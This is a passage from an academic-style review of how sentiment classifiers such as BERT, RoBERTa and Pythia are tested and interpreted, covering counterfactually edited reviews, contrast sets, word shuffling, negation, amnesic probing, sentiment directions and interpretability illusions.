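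A failure rate of 84.8% doesn't show that BERT gets most negation wrong in real reviews. Sentences from one template differ by only a few words, so a single weakness can produce hundreds of failures. The classifier was also trained on film reviews but tested on sentences about air travel. Still, a template can show that a simple construction regularly causes errors. Chen and colleagues could not show this for double negation with only one sentence.

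### Reviews edited to reverse their verdict

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid online workers to reverse the sentiment of positive and negative IMDb reviews. The workers had to keep the text coherent and change no more than necessary. Some replaced adjectives, some put quotation marks around praise to make it sarcastic, and some changed the rating. This produced 2,440 pairs, of which 488 served as the test set. The two reviews in a pair describe the same film, often in mostly the same words, so a classifier that depends on the genre or the cast will get one of them wrong.

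The researchers trained several classifiers, including ELMo vectors feeding an LSTM, fine-tuned BERT-base and a linear classifier on word counts. The table gives accuracy in percent on the original test reviews and on their edited versions:

| Training reviews | Word counts, original | Word counts, edited | ELMo, original | ELMo, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
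| 1,707 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 81.9 | 66.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 19,000 original | 87.8 | 60.9 | 86.5 | 64.3 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 1,707 original and 1,707 edited | 83.7 | 87.3 | 85.0 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

With the small training set, the ELMo-based classifier scored 15 points lower on the edited reviews than on the originals, and BERT scored 5 points lower. Training the ELMo-based classifier on eleven times as many original reviews improved its results on original reviews but made them slightly worse on edited ones, as one would expect if it had learned more cues that go with a verdict without expressing it. The linear classifier, whose weights are easy to read, had learned that "romantic" was positive and "horror" negative. Those words stopped predicting the label once the training data contained both versions of each review.

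Part of the drop may also occur because edited reviews are unusual text, combining new praise with sentences that a disappointed viewer wrote. BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. When trained only on edited reviews, it scored 90.8% on those and 80.4% on originals, so accuracy also falls when the model moves from edited reviews to originals.

Results on other kinds of text suggest that the pairs still taught BERT something useful. The researchers compared training on 3,400 reviews, half of them edited, with training on 3,400 originals. Including the edited reviews raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. The ELMo-based classifier gained five points on Yelp but showed no notable gain on the other two.

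In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had researchers who knew each dataset well make the edits. A text and its edited versions form a contrast set. On IMDb, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original test data to 84.2% on 488 edited reviews. Team members who classified reviews that others had edited did nearly as well on the edited versions (93.9%) as on the originals (94.3%).

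Gardner and colleagues also report consistency, the share of contrast sets in which the classifier labels every version correctly. BERT's was 77.8%, about as low as its two accuracies allow, since it misclassified 6.2% of the original reviews and 15.8% of the edited ones, and those errors can affect at most 22% of the pairs. BERT therefore hardly ever got both versions of a review wrong. Because the two versions have opposite labels, getting exactly one wrong means giving both the same label. So in roughly a fifth of the pairs, reversing the review's verdict didn't change BERT's answer. This estimate is approximate because the 93.8% accuracy on original reviews may have been measured on the full test set and not just on the reviews in these pairs.

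A contrast set can show that a classifier fails on some small changes to a text, but a classifier that passes may still fail on others, because nobody can write down every possible change. Gardner and colleagues point out that templates and ordinary test sets have the same limitation.

### Shuffling the words

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, tested whether predictions stayed the same when the words of a sentence were randomly shuffled. They fine-tuned the 12-layer versions of BERT, RoBERTa and a related model, ALBERT, on SST-2. They then shuffled validation sentences that a classifier had labelled correctly, half of them positive and half negative. On average, 84.0% of the predictions were still correct. In a separate set of runs with RoBERTa alone, the figure was 84.3%.

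Some of those correct answers are luck. If shuffling makes the prediction random for a share $s$ of the sentences, half of these will still come out right, so the accuracy is

$$1-\frac{s}{2}=0.84,\qquad s=0.32.$$

By this measure, about a third of the predictions depended on word order. On a GLUE task about whether a sentence is grammatical, the value was 0.99.

To find out what the classifiers used instead of word order, Pham and colleagues took the sentences that RoBERTa labelled correctly in five different shuffles and used LIME to find the most important word in each. An opinion dictionary contained 57% of these words. When the dictionary listed the word as positive, the sentence was always positive, and when it listed the word as negative, the sentence was negative 94.4% of the time. They conclude that a single word is enough to predict at least 60% of SST-2's labels.

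The agreement between LIME's top word and the label overstates how well one word can predict a sentence's sentiment. The top word is the one that most supports the classifier's answer, and the classifier was right about every sentence in this group, so the word and the label were bound to agree in most cases. Someone without the classifier would not know which word to pick. In "The plot is slow and repetitive, but the cast is a joy", they could pick "slow", "repetitive" or "joy".

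Pham and colleagues argue that a system that understood language would reject a shuffled sentence or guess at random. But SST-2 offers no way to reject a sentence, and a person forced to choose would probably call a jumble containing "thrilling" and "performances" positive. Keeping the same answer is a mistake only when word order decides the polarity, and SST-2 seems to contain few such sentences. In another experiment, the researchers first trained RoBERTa to spot sentences in which two words had been swapped, then fine-tuned it on SST-2. Its accuracy on shuffled sentences fell from 84.3% to 77.0%, so it had become more sensitive to word order. Its accuracy on normal sentences averaged 94.2%, compared with 94.5% without the extra training, so the added sensitivity brought no benefit on this dataset.

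### Negation and sarcasm in current models

Negation still causes errors in much larger models, although the recent tests concern factual questions and logic more than sentiment. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six benchmarks. A model that answers "Madrid" to "What is the capital of Spain?" should name some other city when asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" The researchers counted how often a model that had answered the original question correctly gave the same answer to the negated one.

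| Model | Same answer after negation |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 60.9% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 37.4% |

Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it. Within the Gemma family, larger models did better. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises an opposite finding from 2023 by Truong and others, that the larger models of that time were no more sensitive to negation than smaller ones, or were less sensitive.

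People rarely ask for something that is not a capital, so a model might treat the "not" as a typo, although Yoon and colleagues did check that each question was grammatical and unambiguous. The task also differs from judging sentiment because the model has to produce an alternative, not just recognise that "not good" isn't praise. The Llama model that did worst here was the same size as the one that did well on SST-2 when Di Palma and colleagues prompted it. As with BERT, a high score on SST-2 doesn't rule out poor handling of negation elsewhere.

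*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that most models were nearly perfect on ordinary prompts and much worse on negated ones, even though a separate measure showed that negation did affect their internal processing. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy changed dramatically depending on whether the same meaning was expressed with a prefix, as in "improbable", or with the word "not", a difference that a template with only one of those forms would have missed.

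The better large language models seem to have largely solved sarcasm detection, at least on one recent test. In 2024, large language models still did worse on the benchmark SarcasmBench than smaller models trained specifically on sarcasm, according to *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026). *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) tests whether models can sort short posts into categories, including a set whose sarcasm is hard to detect. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified all of the sarcastic posts and GPT-5 Mini 99.0%, but GPT-4o-mini identified only about 26% and GPT-5 Nano 4.6%. Size and price don't fully explain the failures, because Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B identified 86.2% and costs less than GPT-5 Nano. Anyone using a cheap model to process reviews in bulk would need to test that model on sarcasm.

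Mixed opinions were the largest group of opinionated sentences among the errors that Barnes and colleagues collected, but tests of current models on them are harder to find. Better models won't remove all the difficulty of classifying these sentences, because a single label for a whole sentence can't record both praise for the cast and criticism of the plot.

### One correct answer and consistent answers

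The strongest models of 2026 show a gap similar to the one between BERT's accuracy and its consistency on contrast sets. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 prompts that are easy for people, in families of four close variants, and ran 18 models on each prompt several times. The prompts cover reasoning, counting, visual perception and following instructions, not sentiment.

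The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. When the researchers required a model to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family, the average for those five fell to 85.8%, and the best reached 92.4%. Among all 18 models, the weakest was consistent on only 18.6% of families, although it nearly always got at least one answer right.

Some of this gap arises because each additional variant is another chance to make an error. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent random errors, will get all four variants right only about 89% of the time ($0.97^4 \approx 0.89$). Requiring consistency therefore exposes occasional random errors as well as systematic ones, and telling them apart requires running the same prompt repeatedly. If a model always fails one variant and always passes the others, something in that variant is responsible,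 but if its answers to the same prompt vary, the wording can't be the whole explanation.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the results are weaker evidence of how reliably these models handle text. The selection of prompts also affects the scores, as it did for the 836 sentences. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Scores on the exam therefore measure reliability on tasks that a recent model had already got wrong, and would probably be higher on easy tasks picked at random.

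## Changing the vectors to see whether the model uses them

Researchers can test whether a classifier uses the information that a probe detects in its vectors. They run a sentence through some of the network's layers, change the vectors in one specific respect, then run the remaining layers and check whether the output changes.

### Properties that a model encodes without needing them

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on a task for which one property was useless, then probed for that property. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From a collection of 392,702 training pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Recording the tense of these verbs can't help a network with these pairs, because it never varies. For comparison, they trained the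 same networks on the same number of pairs from the full collection.

A probe then classified new sentences as past or present tense. For a BiLSTM that averages its word vectors, the probe was 82.8% accurate when the BiLSTM had been trained on past-tense pairs and 82.9% accurate when it had been trained on ordinary pairs, while guessing would give 50%. The probe therefore detected tense almost equally well whether or not the BiLSTM's training task involved it.

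Most of the tense information came from the GloVe vectors that the networks started with. When the researchers replaced these with random vectors and trained the same BiLSTM on the full collection, the probe's accuracy dropped from 82.5% to 61.4%. But networks can pick up information the task doesn't require even without pretraining. In an artificial task, the network had to determine whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, though less well in smaller networks.

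Ravichander and colleagues didn't test transformers. But BERT and RoBERTa had far more pretraining than GloVe vectors, so a classifier built on either model probably also contains a lot of information it doesn't need.

### Removing a property by repeated projection

If a classifier uses a property, removing that property from the vectors should change its output. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, remove properties with the help of linear classifiers. For a property with two classes, they train a classifier with weights $w$, whose answer depends on a vector $x$ only through $w\cdot x$. Then they subtract the part of $x$ that lies along $w$:

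$$x' = x-\frac{w\cdot x}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w .$$

Now $w\cdot x'=0$ for every word, so this classifier gives every word the same answer. Other directions may still encode the property. The researchers therefore train a new classifier on the altered vectors, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common class. They call this method iterative nullspace projection, or INLP.

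INLP leaves behind information that only a non-linear classifier can use. Ravfogel and colleagues applied it to the GloVe vectors of words with male or female associations. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly before INLP and was right 49.3% of the time after 35 rounds of it. A classifier with a hidden layer was still right 85.0% of the time. BERT's own layers are non-linear, so they too might recover a property from what INLP leaves behind.

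### Amnesic probing in BERT

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to remove grammatical properties from BERT-base's top-layer vectors, one at a time, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In the main experiment they left the words unmasked, so BERT mostly had to reproduce a word already in its input, which is why its accuracy was about 94% before any property was removed.

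Removing anything from the vectors may make the model perform worse, so the researchers removed the same number of random directions as a control. If this did as much harm as removing the property, they concluded there was no evidence that BERT used the property. In a second control, they gave the correct labels back to the model as extra numbers and retrained the output layer, to see whether restoring the property alone could make up for the loss.

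| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Most common class | Word prediction, original | Word prediction, property removed | Word prediction, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 11.4% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
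| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, yet removing that information did not harm word prediction. Across the six properties tested, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for word prediction was only 0.09. Six properties are too few for a precise correlation, but the phrase-start result is enough to show that a probe's success doesn't establish that the model uses the information.

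The exception applies to the top layer of unmasked BERT. When BERT had to predict a masked word, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for removing random directions, and removing it from the middle layers had a larger effect. BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them at the top.

The result for grammatical relations is weak for a different reason. INLP removed 738 of 768 dimensions, and removing that many random directions also ruined word prediction. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment and found that random removal did more harm than INLP, with accuracy falling to 4.7% after random removal and 8.7% after INLP. The same happened with a finer set of 45 part-of-speech tags. Under Elazar and colleagues'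 rule, these results are not evidence that BERT uses either property.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then tried two methods that remove less. For each class, mean projection removes one direction, the difference between the average vector of that class and the average of the other classes. LEACE is proven to remove all linear information about the property. With mean projection, accuracy fell to 79.5% for grammatical relations, 65.4% for the 45 tags and 86.9% for the 12 parts of speech, while random removal left it at about 94% each time. So BERT does use these properties, but INLP had greatly overestimated how much. The loss for the 12 parts of speech was 7 points, compared with 32 in the original study. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had already reported that one targeted projection disturbs the similarities between words less than INLP's repeated projections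 do.

### Restaurant reviews with one opinion changed

Amnesic probing has no independent measure of how large a property's effect should be. For sentiment, editing the text can provide one. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) had online workers rewrite restaurant reviews so that the opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise changed and everything else stayed the same. "Good soup, slow waiter" might become "Bland soup, slow waiter" or just "Slow waiter". This produced 15,089 texts from 2,299 original reviews, and five people rated each text from one to five stars.

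The effect of an edit on a classifier is the difference between its outputs for the two versions of a review. The researchers fine-tuned BERT-base on 1,755 reviews, no two of which were versions of the same original. They then compared the average effects of edits on the model's outputs with the average effects on readers' ratings, both measured in stars.

| Aspect | Negative to positive, readers | Negative to positive, BERT | Positive to unmentioned, readers | Positive to unmentioned, BERT |
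|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 | −1.02 | −0.82 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 | −0.53 | −0.45 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 | −0.47 | −0.23 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two sets of effects well aligned. When an opinion changes from negative to positive, the four aspects rank in the same order by the size of the effect on BERT as on readers. But such a change in the opinion of service affects BERT about 45% more than it affects readers. Good service and good food probably often go together in real reviews, so BERT may attribute some of the food's effect to service.

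The edited reviews can also be used to score explanation methods on BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an LSTM. Each method has to estimate how an edit would change the classifier's five class probabilities, without access to the edited review. The researchers compared the direction of the estimated and actual changes, using cosine distance (0 if they agree, 1 if they are unrelated), and their size. As a simple baseline, they used the classifier's output for a different, real review with the opinions that the edited one should have.

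| Method | BERT, direction error | BERT, size error | RoBERTa, direction error | RoBERTa, size error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Matching review (baseline) | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.83 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.61 |

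S-Learner fits a simple model that predicts the classifier's output from the four opinions. CausaLM retrains the encoder to remove a concept, and ConceptSHAP computes Shapley values for concepts instead of words. TCAV trains a linear classifier to find a direction for a concept such as food, then measures how sensitive the output is to small changes along it. TCAV's estimates of the direction of a concept's effect on the output were no better than random, so a vector that separates opinions of food well may still poorly predict how the model responds to them.

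INLP was among the best methods at estimating the direction of the change in BERT and RoBERTa, but worse than random guessing at estimating its size. On GPT-2, it was no better than random at estimating direction either. The comparison somewhat disadvantages INLP and CausaLM, because they can only estimate the effect of removing an opinion, not reversing it, whereas the baseline uses the intended change. Still, few methods beat this very simple baseline on any measure. *LIBERTy* (2026), a newer benchmark for concept-based explanations, also cites this as CEBaB's main finding.

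### Five ways to find a sentiment direction

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a single direction that represents sentiment in general. They studied GPT-2 and Pythia, two model families that predict the next word.

To find the direction, the researchers used a toy dataset built from one template. Each prompt contains an adjective describing a movie, such as "incredible" or "horrible", and a verb for the writer's reaction, such as "enjoyed" or "hated", and ends with "This movie is". The adjective and the verb always have the same polarity, so the next word should be something like "great" or "terrible". The dataset has eight verbs and 85 adjectives. The researchers used 55 of the adjectives to find the direction and the other 30 to test it.

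They took the vectors at the adjective's position, one layer at a time, and tried five methods of finding a direction for sentiment. The simplest subtracts the average vector of the negative adjectives from that of the positive ones. K-means divides the vectors into two clusters without using labels and takes the line between the cluster centres. Principal component analysis (PCA), which doesn't need labels either, takes the direction in which the vectors vary most. Logistic regression trains a linear probe and uses its weights. Distributed alignment search (DAS) also uses the model's output, adjusting a direction until swapping the vectors' positions along it has the greatest effect on whether the model prefers a positive or a negative next word.

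In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the cosine similarities between the five directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, while none of the five had a similarity above 0.03 with a random direction. The five directions agree partly because the toy prompts are identical apart from the adjective and the verb, so polarity is bound to be one of the main differences between the vectors. Xue and colleagues clustered RoBERTa's vectors for real tweets and found almost no match between the clusters and sentiment in the lower layers.

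### Swapping sentiment between two reviews

To test whether a direction affects the output, Tigges and colleagues swapped the sentiment of one text for that of another. If $d$ is the direction, with length 1, $h$ is a vector from the first text and $h^{*}$ is the corresponding vector from the second, the model continues with

$$h' = h-(h\cdot d)\,d+(h^{*}\cdot d)\,d .$$

The vector gets the other text's position along $d$ and keeps everything else. The researchers call this directional activation patching.

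They also tried it on real reviews, using phrases from the SST test set. They dropped the 17% that the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model misclassified and formed 460 pairs from the rest, matching phrases with the same number of tokens. They then added "Review Sentiment:" after each phrase and checked whether the swap reversed the model's preference between "Positive" and "Negative" as the next word.

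| Direction | Answers reversed, toy prompts | Answers reversed, SST |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| Difference of averages | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Every figure comes from the layer that gave the best result. It is still striking that changing a single layer, using a direction found with a few dozen adjectives in one sentence, reversed the answer for about 246 of 460 pairs of real phrases.

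The table also shows that the choice of method matters much more on real text than the similar directions in GPT-2 would suggest. On SST, DAS reversed three times as many answers as any other method. The filtering restricts this result to phrases that the model handles well. That is reasonable, because the model must give a correct answer before it can be reversed, but it excludes phrases on which the model may use sentiment differently.

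The sentiment direction is also only part of the mechanism. In GPT-2, the researchers identified nine attention heads that account for most of the model's performance on the toy prompts. Patching only the sentiment direction in these heads at the adjective and the verb reversed 58.3% of the answers, while patching all directions there reversed 97%.

### Removing the direction and the role of commas

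In another experiment, Tigges and colleagues removed the direction. They used the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia and SST reviews that contained at least one comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the paper, reports that removing the DAS direction from every word at every layer lowered accuracy to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76%. Removing random directions changed the result by less than 1%.

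When the researchers removed the direction only at the commas, accuracy fell 18 points to 82%. That drop is 36% of the accuracy above chance and nearly half of the total loss. Replacing each comma's entire vector with the average comma vector lowered accuracy by 19 points, so sentiment along this direction seems to account for most of what the commas contribute.

The "nearly half" figure is for accuracy, and the commas' share is smaller by another measure. The model's preference for the right answer, measured as a difference between logits, fell by 71% when the researchers removed the direction everywhere and by 18% when they removed it only at commas, so commas account for about a quarter of that effect. The two measures can differ because accuracy changes only when a preference reverses.

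Pythia and GPT-2 read from left to right and can collect a phrase's sentiment at the comma that follows it for later use, even though the comma itself expresses none. The researchers call this summarization and tested it with short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them. Swapping the attention heads' information about the phrases before the commas changed the model's preference by 38%, swapping it at the commas alone changed it by 37%, and swapping both changed it by 75%. In stories with full stops instead of commas, the effect of the stops rose from 0.29 times that of the phrases with no extra text to 1.15 times when the researchers inserted 22 irrelevant tokens.

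A high attribution score for a comma could therefore describe the model accurately, even though it would look like an error to a reader.

### How negation moves a word along the direction

Tigges and colleagues also tested whether a word's position on the sentiment direction reflects negation. In "You never fail", "fail" is on the negative side in GPT-2's early layers and moves to the positive side in later layers. In 27 such examples, they compared the negated word's position at layers 1 and 10. The word changed sides in 96% of cases with the DAS and k-means directions, 100% with logistic regression, 89% with the difference of averages and 78% with PCA.

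This supports the idea that the direction represents sentiment in context and not just a list of word scores. But the 96% is 26 of 27 examples, and comparing positions without intervening shows only that the information changes, not that the model's answer depends on the change. The comparison also needs a control using the same words without negation, to check that words don't simply drift along the direction between layers.

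Some individual units in GPT-2 give a clue to how this works. One responds to "hesitate" when it follows a negation, and another to "but" after "not bad", though the researchers describe these cases as anecdotal. Their patching concentrated on attention heads, so it does not show how the model carries out the reversal.

### A shared direction and a large remainder

The toy prompts use a single tone. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) varied the tone and the intended audience while keeping the event the same. In one event, for instance, a restaurant changes the time of a reservation and tells its guests either clearly or confusingly. GPT-4o wrote a positive and a negative version of each of 221 events in four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and again for four audiences (specialists, the general public, children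 and peers), making 3,536 texts.

For each pair, the researchers subtracted the negative text's vector from the positive one's to get a difference $\Delta$. They summed the differences for 155 training events and scaled the sum to length 1 to get a shared direction $B$. They then tested $B$ on 33 other events with Llama, Mistral and Gemma models.

The average difference for the test events had a cosine similarity of 0.953 to 0.975 with $B$. But for a typical single pair, $B$ captured only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference,

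$$\frac{(\Delta\cdot B)^2}{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}.$$

Both can be true because averaging cancels whatever varies from pair to pair. Suppose that every difference consists of one unit along $B$ and two units in some direction at right angles to it, and that this second direction is different and unrelated for each pair. Then $B$ captures $1/(1+4)=20\%$ of each squared difference. In the average of $n$ pairs, the part along $B$ is still 1, but the rest shrinks to $2/\sqrt n$, so the cosine similarity with $B$ is

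$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+4/n}} .$$

This is 0.45 for a single pair, 0.94 for 33 pairs and 0.985 for 132 pairs. The test set had 33 events in four tones, or 132 pairs, and the measured values lie between 0.94 and 0.985. One would expect this if the four versions of an event share part of their remainder.

After removing $B$, Du and colleagues could still identify the tone and the audience from what remained of the differences, and did so better than with shuffled labels. They also added tone directions, with any part along $B$ removed, to Llama's vectors while it wrote. A GPT-4o judge chose the steered text over various controls as the better match for the target tone in 564 of 608 comparisons, and 150 of 152 steered texts kept the requested polarity. Tone and polarity can therefore vary separately, at least in this model.

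Du and colleagues conclude that a single direction doesn't fully describe how these models represent sentiment. But the two texts in a pair also differ in what happened and in many of their words, so part of the difference outside that direction may have little to do with sentiment. A direction that accounts for a small share of the length can also still have a large effect. In BERT, the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones that mattered most for predicting words. Pythia lost 76% of its accuracy above chance without its sentiment direction, which is consistent with Du and colleagues' results.

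### What applies to ELMo, BERT and RoBERTa

The same techniques can be applied to ELMo, BERT and RoBERTa, because removing or swapping a direction requires only the vectors and a way to run the rest of the network. Elazar and colleagues did this with BERT. The closest work on sentiment is CEBaB, which used INLP to remove opinions about single aspects from BERT and RoBERTa. None of the studies discussed here removed or swapped a general sentiment direction in any of the three encoders.

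The finding about commas is less likely to carry over. In Pythia, the vector for a word can't contain anything about later words, so the model has to collect sentiment at a later position. BERT and RoBERTa can combine information from the whole sentence at any position, and fine-tuning trains them to put the information the classifier needs into the CLS vector. Tigges and colleagues compare the commas to BERT's classification token. ELMo is a mixed case, because each half of its vector comes from an LSTM that runs in one direction, but the sentiment network on top receives both halves. A researcher would also have to follow the effect of a change through that separate network.

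The output differs too. Pythia answers by predicting the word "Positive" or "Negative", which it learned to do from ordinary text. A fine-tuned BERT classifier has a matrix $W$ trained for this one task. With two classes, its answer depends on the CLS vector $C$ only through

$$(w_{\text{pos}}-w_{\text{neg}})\cdot C,$$

where $w_{\text{pos}}$ and $w_{\text{neg}}$ are the rows of $W$. The classifier therefore has a single decisive direction at its top layer by construction, whatever BERT learned. Removing it would make every answer the same, and that would reveal nothing about sentiment. A useful experiment would have to change a lower layer, or use a direction found in the frozen encoder before fine-tuning.

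### When the change itself produces the effect

An intervention can create vectors that no real text would produce, and the network's response to them may have little to do with how it normally works. Abraham and colleagues warn about this, and Tigges and colleagues give the same warning about DAS.

For example, suppose a network represents each text as a vector of three numbers, $(a,b,c)$. The vector is $(1,0,1)$ for positive texts and $(-1,0,-1)$ for negative texts. The later layers ignore $a$ and compute the score $c+2b$. Since $b$ is always zero for real text, the network's answer depends only on $c$.

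Swapping the position along $d=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, a direction that doesn't involve $c$, turns the positive vector into $(0,-1,1)$. Its score is $-1$, so the answer changes from positive to negative. This happens because $a$ differs between the two texts and the swap transfers that difference to $b$, which was never active before. Removing the direction is also misleading, because it turns the positive vector into $(0.5,-0.5,1)$, whose score of 0 suggests that the network has lost its information about sentiment.

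The difference of averages can't lead to this mistake here. It points along $(1,0,1)$, and swapping along it turns the positive vector into the real negative one. DAS could select the misleading direction, because its training rewards any direction that changes the answer. A comparison with random directions wouldn't expose the problem, since hardly any random direction would change the answer this way.

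This makes the gap between DAS and the other methods on SST hard to interpret. DAS may have found the direction that Pythia uses, which the simpler methods only approximate, or part of its 53.5% may come from vectors that do not normally occur in the model. The 76% loss of accuracy also depends on DAS. However, the DAS direction was close to the others in GPT-2, and it worked on real reviews after training on toy prompts, which would be less likely if it reflected only a quirk of those prompts. The 12% to 17% from the simpler methods is safer evidence that sentiment along a direction affects the answers.

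Edited texts avoid the problem, because each one is a review that somebody could have written. They show how large an effect should be, though not which vectors are responsible for it. If removing the opinion of the food from BERT's vectors changes its rating far more than deleting the remark about the food from the review, the removal has probably damaged other information as well.

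## How far inspection supports a judgment of understanding

Probes, attribution methods and interventions produce numbers, which a person then has to interpret to reach a conclusion such as "BERT can tell the two senses of 'like' apart". Often this means reading a handful of sentences and deciding what they have in common. A careful reader can get this step wrong even when every number is correct.

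### A BERT neuron with three apparent meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied the common practice of inferring what a neuron detects from the theme shared by the inputs that give it the highest values. They ran 624,712 sentences from four text collections through BERT-base, without fine-tuning it, and kept the CLS vector from the last layer. They then picked one of the vector's 768 numbers, each of which they call a neuron, and looked for a theme in the ten sentences that gave it the highest values.

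The same neuron in the same network, neuron 221, appeared to respond to different things in different sets of text. With questions from the website Quora, it seemed to detect questions about what a song means. The Wikipedia sentences that activated it most described past events and opened with a date, while those from novels described characters taking out an object, such as a business card from a pocket.

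To find out how common this is, the researchers had two readers look at each of 87 sets of ten sentences. The readers knew which collection a set came from, but not how the researchers had chosen the sentences.

| Ten sentences | Sets | Both readers saw a pattern | Only one reader did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
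| Picked at random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

A random direction mixes all 768 numbers in random proportions, so it is very unlikely to have come to represent one concept through BERT's training. The sentences that scored highest on it still looked as meaningful as those that scored highest on a neuron. A clear theme among a neuron's top ten sentences is therefore poor evidence that the neuron has a special role. The themes also depended on the text, with each neuron showing an average of 2.5 different themes across the four collections.

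Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. First, each collection occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, so the sentences farthest along a given direction come from a different part of the space for each collection. Second, sentences that are close together in the space resemble each other, so they share a theme whether or not the direction has a meaning. Third, people differ in how readily they see themes. One reader found 40 patterns in 25 sets, and another found 23 in 40.

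Their remedy is to repeat the reading on several collections. The researchers checked whether the frequency of a common word rose or fell steadily as a neuron's value increased. Within a single collection, this was true of 23% to 30% of the pairs of neurons and words, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It was true in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs. Some directions in BERT therefore have a stable link to certain words, but fewer than one in ten of the links found in one collection held in all four.

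Most of the evidence about sentiment in ELMo, BERT and RoBERTa comes from film reviews, which are a narrow sample of English. A direction that separates praise from criticism in SST may separate something else in hotel reviews. The sentiment direction in Pythia at least partly carries over to other text, since Tigges and colleagues found it with toy prompts and it also changed the model's answers on real reviews.

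In 15 of the 29 random sets, at least one of the two readers saw a pattern. This raises a separate worry about the experts who examined BERT and the ELMo-based classifier with DeepNLPVis. Each of them worked alone, and they may also have seen patterns that weren't there. The comparison is loose, since the experts also had scores for each word, and Bolukbasi and colleagues used a frozen CLS vector that had not been fine-tuned for any task. Still, the result suggests having a second person read the same displays, with some random ones mixed in.

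### Whether explanations help people predict a classifier

Someone who has learned from an explanation how a classifier works should be better at predicting its answers. Hase and Bansal (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Explainable AI* with 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The text classifier, an LSTM network trained on the Movie Review dataset, was 80.9% accurate.

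In one test, the students studied 16 sentences with the classifier's answers and predicted its answers to new ones. They then studied the same 16 sentences with explanations added and made their predictions again. In the other test, they saw a sentence with the classifier's answer and predicted its answer to an altered version, first without an explanation and then with one. The researchers chose the sentences so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so students couldn't succeed by simply naming the correct sentiment.

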